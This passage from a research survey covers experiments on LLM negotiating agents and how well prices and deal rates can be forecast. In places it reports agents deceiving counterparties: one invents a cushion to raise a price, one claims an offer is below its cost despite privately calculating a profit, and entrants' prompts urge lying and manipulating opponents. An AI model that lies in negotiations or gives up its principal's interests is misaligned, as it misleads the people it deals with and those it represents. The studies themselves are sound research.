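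According to Anthropic, the market fell short mainly because of this kind of missing information, rather than the way the agents traded. That limits how much a better bargainer can help, because an agent that is wrong about what its principal wants may negotiate very well and still get the wrong book. A designer therefore has to forecast both whether the agent will get the book it is after and whether its principal will like that book.

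Anthropic then reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The same person's agent could be tough in one rerun and accommodating in the next, which avoids the main weakness of the earlier evidence on instructions.

The model still mattered more than the instructions, but agents told to be tough and unsparing did slightly better, according to 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), a Chinese news article based on reporting by the *Financial Times*. This is compatible with the earlier result. The office market's estimate of how aggressive instructions affected what buyers paid was uncertain by about $4 either way, so it would easily have missed a small advantage.

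### Agents that settled for worse books

凤凰网 reports that some of the more cooperative agents deliberately accepted books their principals had ranked lower, so that every agent could get a book.

Suppose two books are left for two participants, Ana and Ben. Ana ranks them second and fifth, and Ben wants only the one she ranks second. An agent that considers only Ana's preferences takes her second choice and leaves Ben with nothing, while a cooperative agent takes her fifth choice so that both of them get a book.

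This is not a limit breach if Ana is willing to accept either book. In the results it would look like weak bargaining, since Ana gets less than she could have, but it is harder to predict. A designer can measure how easily a weak bargainer gives in by testing it against a few opponents. Ana's agent gave way because Ben would otherwise have had no book, which her designer could not have known before trading started. Rubinstein's formula doesn't cover this case either, because it assumes each player cares only about their own share.

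Ana might well approve of the choice, since the event was meant to get everyone a book and Ben is a colleague. A firm would probably object if its purchasing agent accepted worse terms so that the seller could also supply a competitor. The *Financial Times*, citing two people familiar with Anthropic's thinking, reports that the company has been asking law firms how lawyers look after a client's interests while also reaching a fair outcome. Anthropic declined to comment.

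## The MIT competition and other tests of what instructions change

In Anthropic's office market, aggressive instructions did not measurably change what buyers paid, but people there were trading different goods. A cleaner test would give many differently instructed agents the same model and the same thing to bargain over. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) describes an online competition that did this. In February 2025, 278 people from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for agents that then bargained with each other. The journal PNAS later published the study.

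### One model, many sets of instructions

Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini at a low temperature of 0.20. In a sentence placed before every entrant's text, the researchers told the model to pretend it had never learned anything about negotiation and to take all its behaviour from the advice that followed. In pilot tests, agents followed the entrants' strategies more closely when this sentence was included. Instructions may therefore have had more effect in the competition than they would in a firm that doesn't use such a sentence.

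In the preliminary round, 254 agents bargained over the price of a used table. The entrants then saw how their agents did and could rewrite the agents' instructions. In the final round, 197 agents bargained over a used chair, an employment contract and a rental contract. In each scenario, every agent met every other agent twice, once in each role, for a total of 180,098 negotiations across both rounds.

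In the chair negotiation, the seller could instead sell to a store for $40, and the buyer could get a similar chair from the store for $120. These reservation values left a bargaining range of $80. The two contracts covered several issues, and because the sides cared about different ones, both could gain by trading concessions. Each side earned up to 3,500 points for the terms it got, or 500 if the talks failed. The researchers call one side's gain the value it claims, and the two sides' combined points the value they create.

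### Scoring warmth and dominance

Vaccaro and colleagues had another model, GPT-4.5, rate how much each set of instructions emphasized warmth and dominance, each from 0 to 100. Warmth meant being friendly and empathetic, and dominance meant being firm and pushing one's own interests. The instructions for "Therapist 2.0" were to build rapport above all else and then use whatever it learned to get "every drop of value" out of the deal, and they scored 95 for warmth and 85 for dominance. The instructions for "The Art of the Deal", which were to lie and manipulate, scored 0 for warmth and 100 for dominance.

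One of the researchers also rated a fifth of the instructions by hand, and these ratings agreed well with the model's. The scores measure the text of the instructions, not the agent's behavior, so a designer could calculate them before the first negotiation.

### More deals, slightly worse terms

The table shows how much an agent's gain from a completed deal changed, on average, between a score of 0 and a score of 100. The average gains are approximate.

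| Scenario | Average gain per deal | Warmth, 0 to 100 | Dominance, 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table | $50 | −$12 | +$1 (not significant) |
| Chair | $40 | −$2 (not significant) | +$8 |
| Employment contract | 2,140 points | −66 points | +56 points |
| Rental contract | 2,730 points | −179 points | +20 points (not significant) |

Warm agents got somewhat worse terms, and dominant agents got somewhat better ones in two of the four scenarios. The $8 for the chair is a tenth of its range, equivalent to $4 for the bicycle, and the $12 for the table is equivalent to about $5 for the bicycle.

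Warmth had a much larger effect on whether the agents agreed at all. Deal rates averaged between 63% and 75% across the four scenarios. The published coefficients imply that raising warmth from 0 to 100 increased the deal rate by roughly 20 percentage points in each of the three final scenarios and by about 40 in the table scenario. Dominance had no clear effect on the deal rate.

Warmth therefore helped when failed talks are counted too. The warmest agents gained about $12 more per negotiation than the coldest for the table, $6 more for the chair, 223 points more for the employment contract and 452 points more for the rental contract. Agents earned only 500 points from a failed rental negotiation, so closing more deals easily made up for losing 179 points on each.

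Warmth also raised the value created, by about 680 points for the employment contract and 1,040 for the rental contract, but only because warm agents closed more deals. It made no clear difference to the value created in completed deals. Dominance reduced that value by 13 points out of about 4,290 for the employment contract and 34 out of about 5,470 for the rental contract, which is too little to matter.

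The entrants chose their own wording, so warm instructions may also have differed from cold ones in other ways. One entrant's instructions, for an agent called "Loser", were just "Be the worst negotiator possible", and they scored 0 on both scales. As a seller, this agent refused to take less than $200 for the chair and made no deal. Entries like this lower the average deal rate for cold agents, but for reasons other than coldness. Adding friendly phrases to a good set of instructions might therefore change the deal rate by less than 20 points.

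### What the scores explain

Warmth was associated with more deals in all four scenarios, so a designer could expect the same in a fifth. The effects on terms were less consistent. Dominance had a clear effect for the chair but not for the table, although both were simple price negotiations over used furniture.

The opponent's instructions also mattered, and in every scenario an agent gained more from a warm opponent than from being warm itself. In negotiations over the table, 100 points of warmth in the opponent were worth $27 per negotiation, compared with $12 for 100 points of the agent's own warmth. The published regressions don't test whether dominance works better against warm opponents than against dominant ones.

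The scores barely predicted the terms of a single deal. In completed deals, an agent's own warmth and dominance scores predicted its gain with an R² between about 0.001 and 0.01. Adding the opponent's two scores raised this to at most 0.02. For the chair, knowing all four scores would reduce the standard deviation of the forecast errors from $29.32 to $29.25.

Knowing exactly which agent was bargaining would have helped little in predicting a single result, even though an agent's identity covers everything in its page of instructions and the two scores don't. Counting failed talks as zero, the best agent averaged $49.13 per chair negotiation and the worst $9.80, but most agents were close together. Their averages had a standard deviation of $4.59, compared with about $31 for single results. Allowing for chance, the agent's identity explains only about 2% of the variation in single results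 for the chair, and between 1% and 3% across the four scenarios.

These percentages probably understate what a designer could forecast, because the regressions pool buyers with sellers and leave out the agent's role, which a designer knows. If every chair had sold for $120, sellers would have gained $80 and buyers nothing, so the results would have had a standard deviation of $40 even though the price would have been entirely predictable.

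Unless the software misrecorded prices, some of the variation also came from agents that agreed to terms worse than their alternative. The averages imply that the table's bargaining range was about $100 wide. If every price had stayed within that range, the standard deviation of the gains could not have exceeded $50, but in completed deals it was $63. Therapist 2.0, for example, sold the chair for $126 to a buyer that had mentioned the $120 store price in its first message. The buyer paid the extra $6 for a "small cushion" that the seller's agent had apparently made up.

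### What the entrants expected

Negotiation researchers had long argued that good relationships help people reach agreement and that assertiveness helps them claim value. Existing theory therefore predicted the direction of the effects correctly, but not their size. The effect of warmth on the deal rate was about twice as large for the table as for the chair.

Many entrants wrongly assumed that a ruthless agent would do best, according to Walsh (2026) in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*. Vaccaro and colleagues compared the instructions of 157 people who entered both rounds. On average, these entrants made their agents less warm and more dominant for the final, although warm agents had gained more in the preliminary round. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) reports that other agents routinely walked away from the agent called The Art of the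 Deal, so it also struggled to claim value.

Warmth might not help in every negotiation. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, told Walsh that it may matter less when one side has such poor alternatives that it has to keep negotiating however the other side behaves. A designer would then need to know how badly the opponent needs a deal to predict whether warmth will help. Some entrants also used manipulative text to make opposing agents reveal private information, which a forecast based on ordinary bargaining would miss.

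The overall winner, "NegoMate", had instructions to write a detailed plan before bargaining. In one printed conversation, it was selling the chair and planned to go no lower than $100, although its alternative to a deal was worth only $40. The chair sold for $100. Someone who read the plan could have forecast that price, but the agent wrote it only after the buyer had bid $80. A single conversation can't show how often such plans predict the price.

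### The same car, different writers

*Agentic Interactions* (Imas, Lee and Misra, 2025) also kept the model constant while different people wrote the instructions, but found that the instructions explained much more. The agents bargained over a 2020 Toyota Camry with 45,000 miles on it. The seller could trade it in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so they had a $4,000 range to bargain over.

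Each participant wrote one set of instructions for a buyer and another for a seller, and could test them in simulated negotiations as often as they liked. They earned a $1 bonus for every $1,000 their two agents gained on average. Everyone therefore had the same goal, unlike in the office market. For comparison, other participants bargained over the same car themselves in real time.

*Agentic Interactions* reports that the agents' results varied at least as much as those of the human negotiators, even though the agents ran on the same model. If the instructions had made no difference, the agents' results would have varied only because of the model's randomness. Ellmo (2026), a company blog that seems to describe the same experiment, reports that the agents' spread was 16.5% larger than the humans' and that 14% of the agents' deals were even splits, compared with 35% of the humans'. These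 figures are second-hand, but if they are right, the midpoint forecast would have been exactly correct less than half as often for agents as for people.

The writers' characteristics, such as gender and personality, explained about 17% of the variation in results. The agents had no information about who had written their instructions, so these characteristics must have affected the results through the wording. Some of the patterns were the reverse of those in human bargaining, so a designer relying on studies of people would have predicted some effects in the wrong direction and would have needed the agents' results to find out which. Even with the right directions, an R² of 17% reduces the standard deviation of forecast errors by only about 9%.

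The text of the instructions explained far more of the variation, at 63%. Imas and colleagues measured this by converting each set into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. If the 63% held for new deals, it would cut the standard deviation of the errors by about 39%. But an embedding usually contains hundreds of numbers or more, so a regression can fit the deals it was built on much better than it predicts others. A designer would need to know how well the regression works on instructions it wasn't fitted to. It also gives no reason for its forecasts, so a designer can't easily use it to decide which sentence to change.

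Instructions explained much more here than at MIT. The MIT entrants wrote a single text to cover all roles and scenarios, while these participants wrote separate instructions for buying and selling one particular car. The 1% to 3% from MIT also averages over both roles, which hides the effect of any instructions that make an agent a good seller but a bad buyer. I expect these differences explain part of the gap, but a direct comparison would need the same measure in both studies.

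### Assigning an emotion

A designer can also change an agent's manner by assigning it an emotion. In *Deal Me Maybe*, Luca, Singh and Lepri (2026) extended the shopping experiment of Zhu and colleagues by assigning the buyer and the seller each an emotion (anger, fear, sadness, surprise or happiness) or none. The instructions named the emotion, told the agent to show it throughout, and added a line of advice, which for fear was "Protect margins cautiously; avoid risky concessions." The researchers did not assume that the models felt anything.

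The researchers tested all 36 combinations on 350 products with five models, each bargaining with itself. They ran each negotiation three times at each of two budgets, for a total of 378,000 negotiations. Like Zhu and colleagues, they measured the buyer's discount as a fraction of the list price. Happy buyers got an average discount of 0.101 and fearful buyers 0.174. On a bicycle with a list price of $100, happy buyers would pay $89.90 and fearful buyers $82.60.

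These averages cover only completed deals. Happy buyers made a deal in 28.9% of negotiations, fearful buyers in 3.5% and angry buyers in 0.4%. The rates are low partly because the buyer's budget was below the seller's cost in half of the negotiations. Counting failed negotiations as zero savings, happy buyers saved about 2.9% of the list price per negotiation and fearful buyers 0.6%. A designer who looked only at the discounts would pick the wrong emotion for a buyer that needs the product.

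The few deals that fearful buyers made may also be unusual. When GPT-4o-mini played both sides and the buyer was fearful, the average sale was 4.1% below the seller's cost. If a product costs the seller 80% of the list price, a buyer with the lower budget can pay at most 64% of the list price, so any sale within that budget means a discount of at least 36%. A few such sales below cost could account for much of the fearful buyers' advantage.

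### Five models, different sizes

The table shows the average discount for four of the six buyer conditions.

| Model | No emotion | Happy | Fearful | Surprised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 2.8% | 9.2% | 12.8% | 9.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.7% | 9.9% | 17.0% | 1.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.8% | 10.2% | 17.2% | 1.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7.5% | 9.5% | 16.3% | 4.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 9.4% | 11.8% | 23.7% | 24.1% |

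Fearful buyers got larger discounts than happy buyers with all five models, which come from four companies. The gap ranged from 3.6 percentage points with GPT-3.5-Turbo to 11.9 with DeepSeek-R1. But the DeepSeek-R1 figure is the least reliable of the five, because its fearful buyers closed only 0.11% of their negotiations, or about 14 deals.

Other effects changed direction from model to model. Compared with no emotion, happiness raised the discount with three models and lowered it with two. Surprise lowered it by 11 points with GPT-4o-mini and raised it by 15 with DeepSeek-R1. All five models are now old, and these results don't show whether happiness or surprise would raise or lower the discount with a current model.

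A designer might have struggled to predict the fearful buyers' larger discount, because the word "fear" could suggest a buyer who gives in quickly, while the advice to avoid risky concessions suggests one who holds out. Luca and colleagues also ran a version that named the emotion without the advice, and deal rates hardly changed: about 29% for happy buyers, 3.6% for fearful ones and 0.4% for angry ones. Naming the emotion was therefore enough to make fearful buyers refuse most deals. The larger discount could still depend on the advice, because the researchers give only deal rates for this version.

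## Experiments on opening offers and disclosed preferences

A designer can also tell an agent what the other side wants. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues at the software company Salesforce tested whether this helps. They had agents negotiate a car deal with ten terms, so an agent could concede something it cared little about in return for something it wanted. The agents identified the other side's priorities well, but they often made concessions without getting anything back. The final price depended much more on the first price named than on how much either side cared about price.

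### Ten terms and a list of priorities

The terms were price, delivery date, down payment, the trade-in value of the buyer's old car, model, colour, interior, warranty, service plan and accessories. For each negotiation, a program drew random weights for the importance of each term to each side. An agent's score for a contract ran from 0, the worst contract it could accept, to 1, its ideal. Because the two sides had different priorities, both could score above 0.5.

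Both agents ran on Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. In some negotiations, one or both received a list that ranked the other side's wishes as critical, important or flexible. The list came with advice on using it, including never to concede something the other side values without getting something in return. The researchers ran 100 negotiations in each condition.

| Who had the list | Buyer's average score | Seller's average score | Failed talks |
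|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Giving the buyer the list made almost no difference. Giving it to the seller raised the buyer's score by 0.069, about three times the standard error. The seller's own score fell by 0.044, which could be due to chance. In a repeat with DeepSeek-R1, the buyer's score rose by 0.070 and the seller's fell by 0.016.

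These averages cover only completed deals. If failed talks count as zero, the buyer's average stays at about 0.56 when the seller gets the list, while the seller's falls from 0.39 to 0.31. But failure rates from 100 talks are only rough estimates. A second test with no lists gave nearly the same scores, but only 5% of its talks failed.

The effect is also small compared with the variation among deals. The published standard errors imply that buyers' scores had a standard deviation of about 0.14, so whether the seller had the list explains only about 6% of the variance in those scores.

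### Concessions that earned nothing

The agents had noticed the lists. Another language model read each agent's written reasoning and recorded what the agent thought the other side wanted. A guess counted as correct if it named one of the other side's five most important features and got the direction of the preference right. Informed buyers' accuracy had passed 0.7 by the middle of the talks. One buyer identified the seller's top three wishes (a higher price, a sedan and annual servicing) in its reasoning before anyone had made an offer. The test was easy for informed agents because the list was in their prompt at every turn, but agents without a list also did better than chance.

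In their offers, sellers tended to move towards what they thought the buyer wanted, and when they did, the terms on their own top priorities usually stayed the same or got worse. When only one side had the list, that side got the least in return for its concessions. If the two sides wanted different models, interiors, warranties or service plans, the buyer got its choice in 63% to 91% of cases. Sellers who gave up their preferred model or interior didn't get a higher price in return. Their prices differed by less than $1,000 from those in deals where the buyer gave way.

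To see what such a concession costs, suppose the two sides are about to agree on $80 for the bicycle when the seller learns that the buyer would like it serviced first. The service would cost the seller $15 and is worth $25 to the buyer.

| Deal | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80, no service | $20 | $20 | $40 |
| $80, service included | $5 | $45 | $50 |
| $100, service included | $25 | $25 | $50 |

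Any price between $95 and $105 with the service would leave both sides better off. A seller who adds the service at $80 creates $10 of extra value but is $15 worse off. In the Salesforce experiment, too, the combined score rose when the seller had the list, but the seller's own score fell.

However, the turn-by-turn measure can make sellers look worse than they are, because it averages the movement in an agent's top priorities without weighting them by importance. Suppose price and service are the seller's top two priorities, and a $40 change in price counts as 1. Adding the service for free scores −0.5, and adding it while raising the price by $20 still scores −0.25, even though the second trade makes the seller $5 better off. The unchanged car prices and the final scores are therefore better evidence of poor bargaining than the negative turn scores.

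The instructions may also have encouraged concessions, because they told both agents that making a deal was important and that any deal above the reservation value was better than none. DeepSeek-R1 buyers also accommodated sellers, but Qwen buyers tended to hold out, so a designer could not assume that buyers running on another model would behave the same way.

### Stating a trade before each offer

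Cosentino and colleagues then tried to fix the problem with a template. Before each offer, both agents had to name one thing to concede, one thing to demand in return, and the package that combined them.

When both agents had lists, the template lowered the buyer's average score from 0.725 to 0.696 and raised the seller's from 0.440 to 0.463. The share of talks that failed rose from 13% to 20%, though with 100 talks in each condition this could be chance. The researchers measured how far each deal was from the nearest contract that neither side could improve on without hurting the other. That distance hardly changed, from 0.053 to 0.058. DeepSeek-R1 showed no clear gain in efficiency either.

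In one exchange, the buyer offered a 15% down payment in return for a $7,000 trade-in allowance. The seller then offered the accessories in return for a $5,000 allowance. Each package made sense by itself, but the seller's reply lowered the allowance the buyer had just asked for and ignored the down payment.

### The first price as a predictor

The car experiment included 123 sedan deals across the four conditions. The final price was only weakly related to the weight that either side put on price, but strongly related to the first price in the conversation. Cosentino and colleagues show this in charts and give no coefficient. A designer could therefore have predicted the final price better from the first offer alone than from knowing exactly how much a principal cared about price.

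Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Rationality*, measured a similar relation between opening and final prices. They had each of two models bargain with a copy of itself 100 times over the sale of an item, with the seller's minimum between 20 and 40 and the buyer's maximum between 60 and 80. The seller always made the first offer. With both prices expressed as fractions of the bargaining range, the rank correlation between them was 0.78 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A rank correlation of 1 means that a higher opening price always went with a higher final price. At temperature 0, the correlations were 0.71 and 0.90.

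The scaling may account for part of this correlation. Sellers often opened at 50 or another round number, whatever their minimum was. Suppose every seller opened at 50 and sold for 48. With limits of 20 and 60, the opening would be 75% of the way up the range and the sale 70%. With limits of 40 and 80, they would be at 25% and 20%. The rank correlation would be perfect even though every seller opened at the same price. Seeing the opening offer would not improve a forecast by someone who already knew the limits and the model's habits.

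*MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) varied the opening offer itself. Final prices were generally highest when the seller opened at 550, lower when the seller opened at 520, and lowest when the buyer opened. The opening therefore seems to affect the price, which fits o3's success with high openings in the Yale tournament.

How much a high opening offer affects the agreed price depends on which model is the buyer. *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (2025) compared two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, as buyers facing a GPT-4o seller that opened high. In 35 of 50 cases, o1 agreed on a lower price than GPT-4o did. In one negotiation over an apartment, the seller wanted $2,550 and the buyer wanted $1,530. The GPT-4o buyer settled at $2,400 and the o1 buyer at $1,950.

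An opening offer can also reveal information that helps predict the final terms. In the Connecticut supply-contract study, Liang and Xu found a correlation of 0.911 between the opening and final quantities when the buyer opened. Most of this correlation arose because high-demand buyers asked for more units and got them. Among buyers of the same type, it was only 0.349 or 0.310, depending on the type. When the seller opened, the correlation between opening and final terms was 0.164 for quantity and 0.381 for payment. A seller's designer, who doesn't know the demand, would therefore learn much more from the buyer's first quantity than the buyer's own designer would.

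### Openings that ignored bargaining power

*LLM Rationalis?* tested whether an agent with good alternatives opens more aggressively than one that badly needs a deal. Its house-sale experiment had a range of $225,000 to $235,000 and used four small OpenAI models that are now old.

The researchers first ran 100 negotiations per model with neither side at an advantage, making this one of the few experiments to measure directly how much results varied from run to run. When the agents could talk freely, the middle half of prices fell within a band about $1,400 to $2,000 wide, depending on the model. That is 14% to 20% of the range, equivalent to $6 to $8 on the bicycle. The median was again $225,000 for GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini, but $226,300 for o4-mini and $228,500 for GPT-4.1-nano. Someone who had seen earlier runs of a model could have forecast its next price to within about $1,000 roughly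 half the time.

The researchers then rewrote the instructions to make one or both sides strong or weak. A weak seller had to sell in a recession, for example, and a weak buyer had a growing family and no other house in view. Weak sellers running on the two GPT-4.1 models still opened at about $235,000, and strong buyers running on GPT-4o-mini opened below $225,000. These openings are approximate because they come from curves fitted to all of an agent's offers. The table shows the median price, in thousands of dollars, when the agents also had a description of the house and recent sale prices nearby.

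| Scenario | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-4o-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong seller | 232.5 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 226.3 |
| Weak seller | 232.5 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 235.0 |
| Strong buyer | 230.0 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 235.0 |
| Weak buyer | 233.8 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 233.8 |

Power had no effect on the median with GPT-4.1-nano or GPT-4o-mini. With o4-mini, weak sellers got almost $9,000 more than strong ones, the opposite of what a designer would expect. The house description mattered more for GPT-4.1-mini and o4-mini. Without it, both had a median of exactly $225,000 in every scenario.

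The printed instructions give strong and weak buyers the same target price, $225,000. Buyers may have opened low just because they were following these instructions, and a designer could have predicted an opening at $225,000 by reading them.

### Exact limits in two-party bargaining

In self-play bargaining over a single good, Erdogan and colleagues compared telling agents each other's price limits with telling them only whether any price would suit both. They ran each of 15 pairs of limits twice, so that each side opened once, for 30 negotiations per condition.

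In these experiments, the scaled Nash product for a completed deal is 4s(1 − s), where s is the seller's share of the surplus. This equals 1 − (1 − 2s)², so if the average over completed deals is N, a forecast that every deal would split the surplus evenly has a root-mean-square error of ½√(1 − N).

| Model | Messages allowed | What agents knew | Average score of deals | Typical error of a midpoint forecast |
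|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 6 | Rough signal | 0.89 | 17 points |
| Grok 4.7 | 6 | Both limits | 0.17 | 46 points |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 | Rough signal | 0.84 | 20 points |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 | Both limits | 0.24 | 44 points |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2 | Both limits | 0.24 | 44 points |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 | Both limits | 0.92 | 14 points |

Full disclosure made the midpoint a very poor forecast for Grok 4.7 and GPT-5.1, but outcomes far from the midpoint can still be predictable. With both limits disclosed, Grok 4.7 sellers averaged 98.7% of the range when they opened and 17.4% when the buyer opened, or $99.48 and $66.96 for the bicycle. Forecasting these two averages instead of the midpoint cuts the typical error from 46 points to about 19, which is still no better than the 17 points for a midpoint forecast under the rough signal. Full disclosure did make it easier to predict whether there would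 be a deal, since the agreement rate rose from 80% to 100%.

Terms were most predictable when the agents could exchange only two messages, so that one side made the only offer and the other accepted or rejected it. In theory, an opener who knows both limits should take almost everything, because even a small gain is better for the responder than none. GPT-5.1 did almost exactly this. Sellers averaged 97.3% of the range when they opened and 0.4% when they responded, compared with 68.8% and 27.4% under the rough signal. The 0.4% average covers at most 15 deals, so no responding seller can have got more than about 7%.

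Information also helped an agent more if it could make the first offer. In two-message talks, the researchers gave both limits to the seller alone. Sellers that made the first offer gained more than they had with the rough signal in all ten models, but sellers that responded gained the same or less in nine of the ten. A responder can't use the buyer's limit to ask for a better price because it makes no offer.

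Every deal over a single good creates the same total gain, and only failed talks waste it, so the lopsided terms were not inefficient. At six messages, full disclosure raised the overall score, which counts failed talks as zero, for seven of the ten models and lowered it for GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4.7. Erdogan and colleagues did not measure the run-to-run spread, so we can't tell from their results whether full disclosure reduced it.

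### Why disclosure hurt the auctions

Full disclosure did reduce efficiency in the same researchers' auctions. Three buyers and three sellers each submitted one final price at the same time. The software paired the highest bid with the lowest asking price, then the next highest with the next lowest. Each pair traded at the midpoint of its two prices if the bid was at least as high as the asking price.

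When agents knew everyone's exact limits instead of only the order of those limits, total gains fell with nine of the ten models. The share of possible gains achieved fell from 94.6% to 64.1% with Claude Opus 5.5 and from 97.4% to 62.1% with Grok 4.7. Sellers asked for prices further above their costs with all ten models, and buyers bid further below their maximums with all but Gemini 3.7 Flash.

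A bicycle seller who knows that the buyer can pay $100 might ask for $90, while a buyer who knows that the seller can accept $60 might bid $70. They could still settle at $80 in two-party talks, but the auction doesn't allow a second offer, so no sale takes place.

### Revising a forecast during the talks

Forecasters can update their predictions during a negotiation. In *Exploring Early Prediction of Buyer-Seller Negotiation Outcomes*, Chawla, Lucas and colleagues (2020) studied how much forecasts improve as a conversation goes on, using negotiations between people over goods advertised on Craigslist. They trained programs on 3,854 completed negotiations and tested them on 630 others. The table shows how often one program's forecast was within 10% of the final price.

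| Part of the conversation seen | Using prices and basic facts | Also using the wording |
|---|---|---|
| One fifth | 65.8% | 67.2% |
| Two fifths | 66.3% | 69.1% |
| Three fifths | 74.8% | 75.3% |
| Four fifths | 86.0% | 88.8% |

A simple forecast made before the talks, the asking price multiplied by the average ratio of sale price to asking price, was within 10% in 56.7% of cases. A program given the conversation reached about 66%, but part of that gain came from the buyer's target price and the type of product, which the program was also given and the simple forecast ignored. The wording of the conversation added at most about three percentage points.

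One negotiation was over a bicycle with an asking price of $300 and a buyer's target of $150. After some talk about the bicycle's age, a second program forecast a price of $225.91. Once the buyer had offered $150 and the seller $225, the forecast fell to $196.70. The bicycle sold for $200. Four fifths of the way through the conversation, both people had already named $200, so late forecasts were accurate in large part because the program could read a price they had more or less agreed on. A forecaster following live talks also wouldn't know when four fifths of the conversation was over, or whether it would end in a deal.

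For agents, how much the first offer improves a prediction varies widely. If Ríos and colleagues' correlations also held for prices in dollars, knowing the opening offer would reduce the typical error by about 37% with Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 59% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. A typical error of $7 on the bicycle would fall to about $4.40 or $2.90, respectively. With Liang and Xu's correlation of 0.381 for payments, it would fall only to about $6.50.

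Forecasters can mispredict later offers if they assume both sides will keep conceding. When two GPT-5.1 agents knew each other's limits and could exchange six messages, 17 of their 30 negotiations reached the last possible offer. In 13 of those 17, the agent making that offer demanded more than it had in its previous one.

The agents' statements can mislead too. In another negotiation published by Erdogan and colleagues, a Claude Sonnet 5 seller had a cost of $22.40 and a GPT-5.1 buyer could pay up to $26.60. The buyer offered $25, and the seller replied that this was below its cost, although it had just calculated a profit of $2.60 in its private reasoning. The buyer then concluded in its own reasoning that the seller's cost was somewhat above $25, and a forecaster who believed the message would have made the same mistake. The buyer raised its bid to $26, the seller again said this was below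 its cost, and the talks failed.

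## How closely each input predicts the terms

The two limits alone predict well whether the agents will reach a deal. In the tournament run by Bergemann and colleagues, predicting a deal whenever a bargaining range existed, and no deal otherwise, would have been right in about 95.5% of the 15,000 negotiations. Knowing which models were negotiating could not have improved this forecast, because even the least successful pairing reached a deal in 83% of the negotiations where one was possible.

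The limits predict deals this well only if the agents try to reach a deal. In the experiment that assigned emotions to agents, angry buyers reached a deal in 0.4% of negotiations, although the two sides' limits allowed one in about half. Predicting a deal whenever the limits allowed one would have been wrong in nearly half of these negotiations.

The limits predict the price more closely when the range between them is narrow relative to the price. In the house-sale experiment, the midpoint could be off by at most $5,000, or about 2% of the price. For the bicycle, it could be off by as much as $20, or 25% of the midpoint price.

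But a designer usually knows only one of the limits. For the hair dryer in the Yale tournament, a buyer's designer who knew the possible values of both limits could be sure that a range of prices acceptable to both sides existed if the buyer's maximum was above $329, and that none existed if it was below $219. These cases cover about 62% of the possible maximums, and in the rest the designer would have to guess. In an ordinary market the designer would know even less, because nobody publishes the possible values of the seller's minimum.

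### Average terms from role scores

Once the limits are known, the models are the best guide to a pairing's average terms. A simple formula combines the two role scores:

buyer's share = buyer's score + (100 − seller's score) − overall buyer average

The middle term is what buyers keep on average against that seller. The overall average in the Yale tournament was 37.1%, so the forecast for Gemini-2.5-Flash buying from o3 is 24.3 + 23.0 − 37.1 = 10.2%. Flash actually kept 11.6%. On the bicycle, those percentages would correspond to a forecast price of $95.92 and an actual average of $95.36.

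These forecasts were calculated for this report from the averages that Bergemann and colleagues published. They look more accurate than they should because each role score includes the pairing it is used to predict. The fourth column of the table corrects for this by using only the other 24 pairings.

| Buyer | Seller | Forecast from role scores | Forecast without that pairing | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
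| Gemini-2.5-Flash | o3 | 10.2% | 9.4% | 11.6% |
| o3 | DeepSeek-V3 | 60.5% | 59.9% | 61.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 40.4% | 42.0% | 37.3% |
| o3 | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 37.5% | 39.7% | 33.4% |

The last row shows the largest miss of all 25. The forecasts made without the pairing's own result miss by an average of 2.0 percentage points, or 80 cents on the bicycle. Always predicting the average of the other pairings would miss by about 11.5 points, or $4.60.

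To make such a forecast, a designer needs each model's results against a common opponent. When both bought from GPT-4.1, o3 kept 55.5% and GPT-4.1 kept 38.9%, so o3 did 16.6 points better. GPT-4.1 kept 47.1% when it bought from DeepSeek-V3. Adding 16.6 points gives a forecast of 63.7% for o3 buying from DeepSeek-V3, without any negotiation between those two. The fourth column of the table averages all 16 such forecasts that the other pairings allow.

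Testing each model against one common opponent is nearly enough to predict the terms of the remaining pairings. A designer who had tested every model only against GPT-4.1, in both roles, could have used those nine pairings to predict the other 16 with an average error of 2.7 points. With any of the other four models as the common opponent, the average error is between 2.5 and 3.5 points. For ten models, this approach would require testing 19 pairings instead of 100.

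The formula works because each model's effect hardly depends on which model it is paired with. The seller's model accounts for about 60% of the variation among the 25 averages and the buyer's for about 39%. Chance and effects specific to certain pairings account for the rest, which is less than 2%.

Deal rates are harder to forecast this way. When the method predicts a pairing's deal rate without using that pairing's own result, it misses by 2.8 percentage points on average, compared with 4.3 for always predicting the average deal rate. DeepSeek-V3 causes many of the errors. As a buyer, it closed 98.8% of its negotiations with GPT-4.1 but only 87.5% with Gemini-2.5-Pro.

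The method fails to predict limit breaches. When GPT-4.1 sold to o3 and the range was empty, the forecast breach rate based on the other pairings was 3.2%, but the actual rate was 11.5%. Nothing in the other results suggested a rate this high, since GPT-4.1 had no breaches against other buyers and other sellers had fewer breaches against o3.

### Predicting self-play from other pairings

A firm can test a model against a copy of itself without a second model, but the buyer's average share won't show whether the model is a strong buyer or a weak seller, since either raises that share. Two models with the same self-play result can therefore be very different opponents.

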